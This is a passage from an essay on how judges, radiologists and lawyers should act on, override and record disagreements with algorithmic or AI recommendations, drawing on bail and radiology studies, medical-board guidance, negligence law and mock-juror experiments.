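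Even if the labels caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the law, their full effect at the upper cut-off would have been 6.5/0.8, or about 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation alone therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. The rate of lenient bail just above the cut-off was 16%, so lenient decisions in these marginal cases rose by 30% to 40%.

This range holds only if judges consulted the labels equally often at both cut-offs, and if those who ignored the labels would have responded much as the others did if they had used them. It was also calculated as if the estimates were exact, although those from before the law are based on less than three months of cases.

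In a simpler check that supports the result, Albright looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. After the labels became compulsory, lenient bail for these defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, even though a judge hardly needs a label to see that they are low-risk.

### Blame, effort or a new opinion

A judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing more about him from a recommendation that applied to everyone at moderate risk, so the recommendations should have had no effect if they worked only by telling judges about risk. Albright concludes that a change in the consequences of a mistake for the judge fits the results better than a change in belief. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can now point out that the legislature advised releasing him.

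In Albright's account, following a recommendation makes an error less bad for the decision-maker, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, going against one makes an error worse. Both have the same effect on decisions. If the AI's clearance protected the radiologist from blame, so that she weighted a miss at less than 6 instead of 20, her threshold would rise above 14.3% and she would send the patient home.

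Albright gives anecdotal evidence for both effects. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law made them. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after his office went against a risk assessment and sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. Albright suggests that a judge in a similar position could lose an election.

Her results don't show that fear of blame was the cause. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, and some may have followed it to save effort. Others may have changed their minds about how lenient to be because they respected the legislature's view. Either reason would have changed how a judge weighed the options without any fear of blame.

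Some judges may even have changed their beliefs about risk. Judges can't tell from the label "moderate" how often such defendants miss court or commit new offences, so a judge could have taken the recommendation as a sign that they do so less often than she had thought. That explanation is less convincing for defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already knew to be the safest. There is therefore strong evidence that changed beliefs alone don't explain the judges' decisions, but weaker evidence that blame in particular was a reason.

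Recommendations have had similar effects elsewhere. Albright cites a study of American immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations, although the risk predictions changed at the same time. She also cites research on sentencing guidelines, which found that officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence. These errors affected the sentences judges imposed, even though they contained no true information about the case.

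The recommendations made Kentucky's judges more lenient, but none of this shows whether they made better decisions. More leniency is an improvement only if they had been too strict before.

### Judges who override an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines whether judges make good decisions when they override an algorithm. It studies bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm predicted whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again and recommended release or detention. Judges often overrode it in both directions.

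To separate skill from preferences, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 70 of 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 because she objects to jailing harmless people more than the algorithm's designers do. If that is her only disagreement, she will release the same 70 plus the 10 with the next-lowest risk scores, and her 80 will miss court or commit crimes as often as the 80 the algorithm ranks safest. If she has useful information that the algorithm lacks, her 80 will do so less often. She has misjudged who was risky if they do so more often.

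Nobody knows how the defendants in jail would have behaved if released. Cases in this city went to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the more lenient judges' records to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, a figure given in both the 2023 working paper and the later version in the *Review of Economic Studies*. In the working paper, they estimate that overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges could have done better by choosing at random whom to override.

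The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference therefore seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

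A hospital or court therefore has to judge overrides by comparing their outcomes with what the AI would have achieved, because counting overrides doesn't show which ones were good. Forbidding all overrides would improve most of these judges' decisions but make the best judges' worse.

The comparison rules out one innocent explanation, that judges override the algorithm only because they want to release more or fewer people overall. But judges may also be trying to avoid other harms, such as damage to their own reputations. A judge might detain a man charged with a violent offence, though she thinks he would behave, because newspapers would report it if he didn't. If she then released a riskier defendant whom no newspaper would notice, her record would look like that of a judge who predicts badly. The researchers got similar results when they counted only violent crimes or weighted offences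 by their harm to society, but neither measure includes damage to a judge's reputation.

Angelova and colleagues found that less accurate judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been out on bail and was now accused of a serious violent crime. They treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event, which would be a mistake of belief. Albright points out that it could also reflect the cost of errors, because a recent scandal makes leniency more dangerous for a judge. Detention rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

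### Radiologists and lung clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied how radiologists checking scans for lung clots behaved over several years of working with an AI. Their data cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists. The hospital system introduced the AI site by site between 2019 and 2022, and about half of the scans predate it. The AI puts a bright orange alert on any scan it flags and shows the image that triggered it.

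Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's flags and 97% of its clearances, but the gap could come entirely from the base rate, which is how common clots are among the patients scanned. The gap therefore doesn't show that radiologists trust the AI more when it finds nothing, or that they worry more about false alarms than about misses.

Of every 1,000 scans read with the AI, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot in 89, and neither did in 878. The AI alone found one in 17, and the radiologist alone in 16. They disagreed almost equally often in each direction. But the AI flags only 106 of the 1,000 scans, so 17 disagreements are 16% of its flags. It clears 894, so 16 disagreements are under 2% of its clearances. (The 97% is an average across radiologists, some of whom read few scans. Across all scans, the figure is about 98%.)

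A radiologist who never looked at the AI's verdicts could produce the same gap. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the radiologist and the AI each have 98% sensitivity and specificity and make independent errors. The AI flags 116 scans, and the radiologist finds a clot in about 96 of those, or 83%. The AI clears 884, and the radiologist finds nothing in about 864 of those, or 98%. She agrees with a much larger share of the clearances even though she ignores the AI in both cases.

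Even so, changes in how often the real radiologists rejected the AI's flags suggest that many did not ignore it. They rejected about 30% in the first year but only 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. Throughout, they kept finding clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI cleared.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later cases that the flags were usually right, in which case it would be sensible to trust them more. They may have begun to rely on the AI without checking it properly, which is known as automation bias. Or the hospital's wish to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits may have made it riskier for radiologists to reject a flag, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

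The flags or the readers may also have changed. The manufacturer improved the software's interface during the study, and more sites and radiologists joined. If the AI had flagged the same share of scans throughout, the fall in rejections should have raised the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by almost 2 percentage points. The researchers saw no clear change in the share diagnosed, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could have hidden such a rise.

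Radiologists also varied widely around the averages. Five years after the AI was introduced, some still rejected about half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, and experience made no clear difference.

Radiologists who agree with the AI equally often may also do so for different reasons. The software recorded how often each radiologist checked a flag by moving the cursor over the image behind it. The quarter of radiologists who checked the smallest share of flags (8%) accepted 81% of the AI's flags. The quarter who checked the largest share (45%) also accepted 81%, while those who checked about 25% accepted 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who checked least mostly relied on their own reading, while those who checked most examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject some of it.

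### The patients who came back

Later scans might suggest who was right. Of 35,896 patients who had a first scan with the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. When the radiologist had rejected an AI flag, both found no clot in 65% of the later scans and a clot in 31%.

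These patients are unrepresentative, because fewer than 4% of all patients came back, and doctors had reasons for scanning them again. A patient whose flag the radiologist wrongly rejected is more likely to return, still short of breath, than one whose flag was false. The 31% therefore probably overstates how often rejected flags were right. Some patients with a missed clot may have recovered without another scan, gone to a different hospital or died.

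Disagreement itself also led to more scans. About 9% of patients returned when only the radiologist had found a clot, compared with 3.5% when neither she nor the AI had. The groups are also small, as the reported rates imply roughly 50 returning patients in the first group and 30 among those for whom the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag.

A clear second scan doesn't prove that the first diagnosis was wrong. Most patients receive anticoagulants once a radiologist confirms a suspected clot, and the clot may have dissolved by the second scan. When the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, the patient would usually have gone untreated, so later scans of confirmed and rejected cases aren't comparable.

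To find out how often rejected flags are right, a hospital would have to follow up a random sample of patients whose flags radiologists rejected, including those who feel well. To find out why the radiologists rejected them, it would also need each one to record, before deciding, how probable she thought a clot was. If two radiologists gave the same probability but made different decisions, the hospital would know that they disagreed about how bad a missed clot is compared with a false alarm.

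## What must doctors do, and record, when they disagree with an AI?

A doctor who disagrees with an AI may have duties to consider its output, to act on it or investigate it, and to record why she departed from it. Regulators and courts mostly define these duties by what she does, not what she believes.

Oddly, a rule about departures from the AI therefore doesn't apply when the radiologist keeps the patient whose scan the AI flagged, even though she thinks the flag is probably wrong. The rule does apply when she keeps the patient whose scan the AI cleared, even though she now agrees with the AI.

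### Considering the output

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) is the national body for the boards that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says that doctors can't ignore a result once an AI has produced it, and that they violate their professional duties if they fail to apply human judgement to it. So the radiologist can't disregard the flag or pass it on without examining it.

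FSMB represents 71 boards, but its statement is guidance and doesn't bind anyone, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. It affects a doctor mainly if her own state's board takes the same view. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) repeats some of FSMB's wording, but it applies to doctors regardless of who introduced the AI into their practice. It therefore covers radiologists, who usually work with whatever software their hospital has bought, whereas FSMB's statement refers to a doctor who "chooses to use AI". FSMB (2026) has asked a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to AI tools that work with little or no supervision by a doctor.

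A doctor must also look at what the AI has cleared. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted* (2022) cites a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration about one radiology tool. The agency advised healthcare providers that someone still has to interpret the images the tool doesn't flag.

In the European Union, the duty will be legally binding, but it falls mainly on hospitals. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to follow the manufacturer's instructions and to assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it. Under Article 14, manufacturers must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias.

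Neither article applies to medical AI yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software that reads scans is normally a medical device, so the later date should apply to the radiologist's AI. The Act lists emergency patient triage among the standalone uses, so a hospital's triage software could come under the rules eight months earlier.

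### Acting on the output, or investigating it

Neither FSMB nor the EU requires a doctor to do what an AI recommends. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular case. But a doctor with the power to override an AI may still fear that her employer will punish her for doing so.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Right to Override Act* in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, but it has not become law. It would require employers to let a health professional override an AI promptly whenever she judged that appropriate for the patient. If they dismissed, demoted or otherwise penalised her for it, a court could award her $5,000 to $20,000 per violation, on top of other remedies. The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the AI's output, so it would protect the radiologist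 when she kept the patient whose scan the AI had cleared.

California came closer to passing such a law. Its legislature approved AB 2575, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). The bill would have banned retaliation against workers who used their professional judgement in caring for patients. If an AI harmed someone, the hospital or software company could not have escaped liability by arguing that a doctor or nurse should have overridden it.

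A nurses' union and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill, while associations of doctors and hospitals opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The California Hospital Association and its allies objected that it would let workers override an AI without review or supervision, and prevent employers from addressing errors of judgement.

The objection has some force. Angelova and colleagues found that nine in ten of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a hospital whose doctors did the same would want to identify them. But a hospital can review how overrides turn out without punishing people for making them. The Senate bill would allow only part of this review. A hospital could study the AI's performance, but its policy would have to forbid sharing data on how often a particular professional followed or overrode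 the AI, except in cases such as a lawsuit.

It is less clear whether a doctor must investigate a flag she disbelieves. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement calls for a second physician, but it is a proposal by philosophers, not a legal duty. A hospital could make it binding on its staff through policy. Without such a policy, whether she must investigate depends on the law of negligence.

### What negligence law asks

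To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and harmed them as a result. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* (2025) describes similar requirements for fault-based claims in Europe. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances, which now include the AI's verdict. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* (2025) adds that radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI.

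Following an AI is not automatically a defence. Suppose the radiologist sends home the patient whose scan the AI has cleared, and he turns out to be bleeding. Existing California law, according to CalMatters, stops her from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A court would ask whether a reasonable radiologist who had suspected a bleed would have discharged him because the AI cleared his scan. The chance of a bleed was 14.3%, so she might well lose.

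Overruling an AI isn't automatically negligent, even when the AI was right. If the radiologist sends home a patient whose scan the AI flagged, and he turns out to be bleeding, she can point out that 98 of every 116 such flags are false. His lawyer would have to show that a reasonable radiologist would still have taken some precaution, such as repeating the scan or keeping him overnight. The lawyer would also have to show that the precaution would have helped, because if no treatment could have saved the patient, her decision didn't cause his injury.

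The doctor could even be negligent for following the AI. If she stopped the heart-valve patient's blood thinner because of a flag she thought was probably wrong, and he had a stroke, she would have to explain why she took a greater risk to avoid a smaller one.

### Why an honest belief is not enough

In each of these cases, the court asks about her conduct. English judges settled the point in *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The haystack caught fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly on his own best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent man because it thought a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be too vague to apply.

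Another reason to judge conduct is that a doctor can reasonably believe that a patient is well and still be wrong to send him home, as the action threshold shows. The American judge Learned Hand put a similar idea into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Under it, a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution whose burden was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For the patient with the flagged scan, a night in hospital has an expected cost of 0.845, and sending him home has one of 3.1. Sending him home would therefore be negligent under Hand's formula, although the radiologist is right to think he probably isn't bleeding.

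Courts seldom do this arithmetic for doctors. They usually rely on expert witnesses for what the profession accepts as good practice. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) is a well-known exception. Eye doctors had attributed a young woman's symptoms to her contact lenses and had not tested her for glaucoma, which affects about 1 in 25,000 people under 40. The profession did not routinely test patients her age. The doctors' initial belief was reasonable for a patient so young, but the Supreme Court of Washington State found them negligent for not testing her, because the test was cheap and harmless and would have helped to prevent severe loss of sight.

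English law combines the two approaches. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis, so the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. A radiologist who dismissed an AI's flags because all her colleagues did would need an expert to explain why that was sensible when a miss is so much worse than a false alarm.

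A doctor's beliefs still matter as evidence of what she knew. If she wrote that a patient had a 15% chance of a bleed and then sent him home, she would have to explain why she thought the risk was acceptable.

### Recording the reason

FSMB expects a doctor to document more when she departs from an AI's recommendation than when she follows it. In both cases, the record must show how she used the AI's output. If she chooses a different treatment, she should also document her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. If she follows the AI, she should be ready to give her reasons, but FSMB doesn't specifically ask her to write them down.

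A medical board can also object to a decision that harmed nobody. FSMB warns that a doctor who follows an AI's recommendation with no reasons of her own may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A court hearing a negligence claim would not decide whether she had met that standard, because there would be no injury to compensate.

FSMB says a doctor's reason for disagreeing with an AI should generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. That reason fits the radiologist's decision to keep the patient whose scan the AI cleared, because a 14.3% chance of a bleed is too high for a discharge. If she wrote that the AI was wrong, her record would be false.

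FSMB accepts that some AI systems are too complex to explain step by step, but it still expects a doctor to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the AI reached its output. This could encourage her to make one up. She can see where the AI marked the scan, and perhaps that the spot is brighter than the tissue around it, but she doesn't know whether the brightness caused the flag. She would do better to cite how often such flags are right.

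The EU's AI Act doesn't require doctors to record why they disagree with an AI. Article 26 requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. A log might show when the AI flagged a scan, but it wouldn't show why the radiologist disagreed.

*Good medical practice* (2024), issued by Britain's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, sets a general duty for doctors to keep clear, accurate and contemporaneous records. These should usually include relevant findings and the decisions they made. By that standard, a disagreement with an AI that affected a patient's care belongs in the notes for the same reason that a colleague's conflicting opinion does.

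American hospitals have separate guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). The two organizations ask hospitals to monitor their AI tools, to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to treat unsafe recommendations as patient safety events. The guidance is non-binding, as Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* notes, and the certification that the trade magazine 24x7 reported in 2026 is also voluntary.

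| Source | Force and place | Consider the output | Act on it or investigate it | Record reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSMB | Professional guidance, US | Doctors must not ignore it | Doctors should respond appropriately | Yes, for departures |
| General Medical Council | Professional standards, UK | As with other evidence | As good care requires | As for any clinical decision |
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Voluntary guidance, US hospitals | Hospitals train staff | Hospitals monitor performance | Hospitals report safety events |
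| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, from August 2028 for medical devices | Hospitals assign trained overseers | Overseers must be able to override | No, but hospitals keep logs |
| Negligence | Law, US, UK and elsewhere | If a reasonable doctor would | If a reasonable doctor would | Mainly useful as evidence |

### How mock jurors judge a disagreement

Michael Bernstein and colleagues have run two experiments on how ordinary people judge a radiologist who contradicts AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the first, from 2025. The participants, 1,334 American adults according to 2 Minute Medicine, read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether she was liable.

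The researchers varied what participants learned about an AI. One group heard nothing about AI, a second heard that the AI had also missed the problem, and a third heard that the AI had found it. The fourth and fifth groups were told the same as the second and third, respectively, plus how often the AI makes that kind of mistake. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
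|---|---|
| No AI involved | Over 56% |
| AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| AI also found no bleed, plus the share of its clearances that are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Disclosing the error rate helped the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed, perhaps because a bleed that a reliable AI misses must be hard to see. Bernstein says that learning about the AI's errors also made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who had contradicted it, which makes sense because dismissing a flag is more reasonable if most flags are false.

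In a real trial, the radiologist's lawyer could argue that about 85% of such flags are wrong, which supports her belief that the scan was clear. The patient's lawyer could answer that the other 15% are right, which is far too many to ignore when a miss can cause brain damage. The second argument bears more directly on what the radiologist should have done.

The second experiment varied how the radiologist read the scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 282 participants read about the stroke patient who received t-PA after a radiologist had dismissed the AI's flag. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, she read it without the AI, then read it again after seeing the flag, and still found no bleed.

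After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. In the first experiment, the result without any AI was close to 53%, so reading twice may remove the extra blame for contradicting an AI.

The radiologist who read the scan twice also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, so the researchers can't tell which difference mattered. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. But the radiologist rejected the AI's verdict in both versions, so deference can't be the explanation. Jurors may have thought she dismissed the verdict too quickly when she read the scan only once.

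### What the vignettes leave out

Real claims rarely reach a jury because most settle out of court, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. The experiments could still matter for settlements, because lawyers negotiate based on what they expect a jury to do. But nobody has shown that these percentages predict verdicts. Real jurors hear opposing experts, deliberate, and have to decide whether the radiologist's error caused the injury. The differences between versions are therefore more informative than the percentages.

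Participants also knew the outcome. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) discusses hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors that a specialist should be excused for missing something they can now see. A radiologist who missed a bleed can usually reply that it looks obvious only because everyone now knows where it is. That defence is harder to make when an AI marked the bleed before anyone knew it was there.

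A more serious gap is that the second experiment can't show whether jurors blame the radiologist for being wrong about the scan or for taking no precaution. She disbelieved the flag, and the patient got t-PA. Participants never judged a radiologist who disbelieved the flag but asked for a quick second opinion before anyone gave the drug. Researchers could add a version in which she reports no bleed, mentions the flag and recommends a repeat scan, and the patient suffers harm anyway.

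They could also test the opposite error, in which a radiologist acts on a false flag of bleeding and the delay in giving t-PA harms a patient who is having a stroke. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* covers earlier experiments by Tobia and colleagues, who found potential jurors surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI in precision medicine, which tailors treatment to the patient. Those experiments were about treatment advice, so they don't settle what jurors would think of a false alarm on a scan.

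### A model note

The radiologist's note on the flagged scan could be short. It assumes that she read the scan before seeing the AI's verdict and that no colleague was free to read it too.

- My reading, before seeing the AI result: no bleed.
- AI result: possible bleed, left frontal lobe (current version, standard cut-off).
- Second look at the marked area: still no bleed seen.
- Action: agreed with the treating doctor to keep him overnight, stop his blood thinner and repeat the scan at 6 a.m.
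- Reason: when our AI flags a scan that I read as clear, it is right about 15 times in 100. A missed bleed would be much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.
- Review: end the precautions if the repeat scan is clear.

This keeps her reading separate from the AI's verdict, so a surgeon who sees the note won't count one opinion twice. It also gives her two readings, as in the more favourable version of the second experiment. The reason refers to both the evidence and the costs, so a reader who disagrees with her can tell which of the two he disputes.

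For the other patient, she would change the last lines. She might write that she first suspected a bleed and the AI found none, and that she now thinks a bleed is unlikely but is keeping him because the chance is still about 1 in 7. "Overrode AI" would be shorter but suggest that she had rejected its reading.

Many disagreements need less. If the AI has marked the falx, "AI mark is on the falx, no bleed" is enough.

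The note also gives the treating doctor the information needed to talk to the patient. FSMB expects doctors to tell patients when and how they use AI in their care, and to explain the diagnosis and treatment options without relying on the AI.

### Are the notes worth writing?

A hospital can learn from such notes why its doctors disagreed with the AI, which it can't learn from their decisions alone. If 30 radiologists reject flags because the marks are on the falx, the manufacturer has a fault to fix. If they reject flags because they think a missed bleed wouldn't matter much, the hospital has a different problem. The notes would also help a patient who wants to know what happened, and a doctor who has to defend a decision two years later.

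Recording why doctors overrule an AI is useful only if they give specific reasons. Kentucky's judges could override a recommendation with a reason as brief as "flight risk", and a hospital that accepts "clinical judgement" as a reason will learn little from its records. A written reason also doesn't prove that the doctor looked carefully. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, warns that making clinicians the final check on an AI assumes that they will review its output effectively, which automation bias and time pressure can prevent.

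The workload depends on which cases need a note. In the lung-clot data of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on about 33 of every 1,000 scans. At a minute per note, recording those disagreements would take about half an hour, compared with almost 17 hours for a note on every scan. The radiologist's own AI flags 116 of every 1,000 scans that look clear to her, and notes on those would take about two hours. The software could fill in its verdict and version automatically.

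A bigger worry is defensive compliance, where doctors agree with the AI to protect themselves. If doctors must give a written reason only when they disagree, as FSMB's statement suggests, a tired doctor can save time by agreeing. She may also fear the consequences of disagreeing. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, warns in the Penn State account that these consequences have become too severe for radiologists, and that patients suffer anxiety and extra tests as a result. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, even a small burden on everyone who contradicts a recommendation can change decisions a great deal.

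A hospital could avoid much of this by asking the doctor for a reason whenever her first reading differs from the AI's verdict, whichever one she then follows. She couldn't escape the paperwork by accepting the AI's verdict. For this to work, she would have to enter her first reading before she sees the verdict, and the hospital would have to stop her from changing that reading afterwards.

Lawyers may object that notes give a patient's side more evidence to use, since each side in an American lawsuit can usually obtain the other's relevant records (a process called discovery). But the disagreement may already be on file. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings in the image archive. If a radiologist there writes nothing, the record will contain the AI's flag but not her reasons for rejecting it. Writing down a probability does carry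 a risk, because it shows that she knew about the danger, and this should worry her most when she can't explain why she accepted that danger.

Hospitals can keep some of their wider review out of court. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest reporting confidentially to patient safety organisations, and a 2005 federal law shields most such reports from use in lawsuits. That law doesn't shield the medical record itself, and neither would the Senate's override bill, because its limits on sharing override data don't apply in malpractice cases.

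FSMB offers no evidence that writing down reasons improves doctors' decisions, as opposed to making them easier to review. A hospital could test this by introducing the notes at half its sites first, then comparing how many bleeds doctors missed and how many patients they kept in unnecessarily in each half.

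## What must lawyers and judges do, and record, when they disagree with an AI?

The law sets how sure a judge or jury must be before finding against someone, whereas doctors have some freedom to choose how sure they must be before they act. This legal requirement, called the standard of proof, works like an action threshold. In a criminal trial, acting means convicting, so a false alarm is a wrongful conviction and a miss is a wrongful acquittal.

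If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is 10/(10 + 1), or about 91%. Suppose a judge sitting without a jury thinks there is a 50% chance that the accused made a threatening phone call. An AI that compares voices then reports a match, which multiplies the odds by 9 and raises her credence to 90%. She now believes he made the call, but she must acquit him because 90% is below the threshold.

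The ratio of ten comes from William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts have mostly refused to put a number on reasonable doubt. A ratio of 5 would give a threshold of 83%, and a ratio of 100 would give one of 99%.

A threshold of 91% also doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, because the ratio depends on which cases come to trial. If 1,000 defendants each had a 95% chance of being guilty, judges who applied the threshold would convict them all. That would produce about 50 wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals.

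In most civil cases, wrongly making a defendant pay is about as bad as wrongly turning a claimant away, so the threshold is about 50%. If the person who received the threatening call sued for damages, the same 90% would be more than enough. American courts use a standard between this and the criminal one, called clear and convincing evidence, when someone could lose more than money, for example by being sent to a psychiatric hospital against their will.

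### Is proof just a high probability?

Many legal philosophers think that proof requires more than a high probability. In the usual retelling of an example Charles Nesson gave in 1979, a film shows 25 prisoners in a yard. One walks away and the other 24 attack a guard, but no faces are visible. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, which is above the 91% threshold. Yet most people think it would be wrong to convict any of them on the film alone, and would think so even if 999 of 1,000 prisoners had joined in.

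Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation is that evidence of guilt must have the right causal connection to the crime. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggest that the evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the accused were innocent. The film fails this test, because it would look the same whichever prisoner had walked away.

A score that predicts crime from someone's age and previous arrests also fails this test. The score would be the same whether or not he committed this particular crime, so a court shouldn't convict him on even a very accurate one. The voice match does better because the AI would probably not have reported a match if somebody else had made the call. The objection therefore applies much more to some AI verdicts than to others.

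A second problem arises when a claim has several parts. Suppose a claimant must prove that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury. If each is 70% likely and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%. Courts usually ask whether she has proved each part, so she would win even though her whole claim is more likely false than true. Either this result is a mistake or the legal standard isn't a simple probability threshold for the whole claim.

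A defender of the threshold can accept much of both objections by treating the threshold as a minimum. A judge who is only 90% sure should acquit, and one who is 96% sure may still have to acquit if her evidence is of the wrong kind. She may also have to disregard the AI's assessment because it is inadmissible, as Cohen's juror had to disregard the confession.

### A lawyer's independent judgement

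Lawyers have duties to their clients and to the court that an AI can't take over. Most American states base their rules of conduct on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to exercise independent professional judgement and give candid advice. Rule 3.3 forbids her to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court, and requires her to correct one she has made.

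The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Its central warning, as quoted by the software company Vaquill, is that using a tool's output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" could breach a lawyer's duties. The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. For instance, a lawyer who has tested a tool's summaries on a sample of contracts doesn't need to reread every contract in the set.

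The opinion also suggests that a lawyer's good experience with a tool may justify checking it less. An article in the National Law Review sharply criticized this advice because manufacturers update their tools constantly, so a tool that was reliable last week may not be reliable today. A lawyer who has come to trust it may then cite invented cases in a filing.

California may adopt a stricter rule. A proposed comment to the state's rule on competence, quoted by Above the Law, would require a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on any AI output she uses for a client. The proposal began with a letter the state's Supreme Court sent to the bar in August 2025, according to LawSites' *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The court also asked for guidance on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little human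 involvement. The ABA Journal's *State Bar of California proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules* reports that the six proposed amendments also cover candour to courts, confidentiality and supervision.

None of them is in force. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page invites responses until 12 January 2027. Even if the bar adopts the wording on verification, it will appear in a comment, which California's rules treat as guidance on what the rules mean, not as a separate basis for discipline. Internet For Lawyers (2026), which keeps a list of state bar guidance, describes verifying all AI output for accuracy as a common theme of that guidance.

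These duties mostly concern checking, but a lawyer can check an AI's work and still disagree with it. Suppose a client would receive $100,000 if he won at trial, and has been offered $55,000 to settle. His lawyer thinks he has a 70% chance of winning, while an AI trained on past cases estimates 40%. Ignoring legal fees, a trial is worth $70,000 on her estimate and $40,000 on the AI's, so they disagree about whether he should take the offer.

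The client decides whether to settle, and he can't decide well if his lawyer hides her disagreement with the AI. Opinion 512 says that clients would reasonably want to know whether a lawyer is using her own judgement on an important matter or deferring to an AI. She should give him both estimates and explain why hers is higher. If she has seen a witness the AI had no information about, that is a reason to prefer her figure, but her confidence alone may not be.

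Neither the Model Rules nor Opinion 512 imposes a general duty on a lawyer to record why she departed from an AI's verdict. She would still be wise to put a short note on the file, because a client who turns down $55,000 and then loses may want to know what she told him.

### Why she must check a citation she believes

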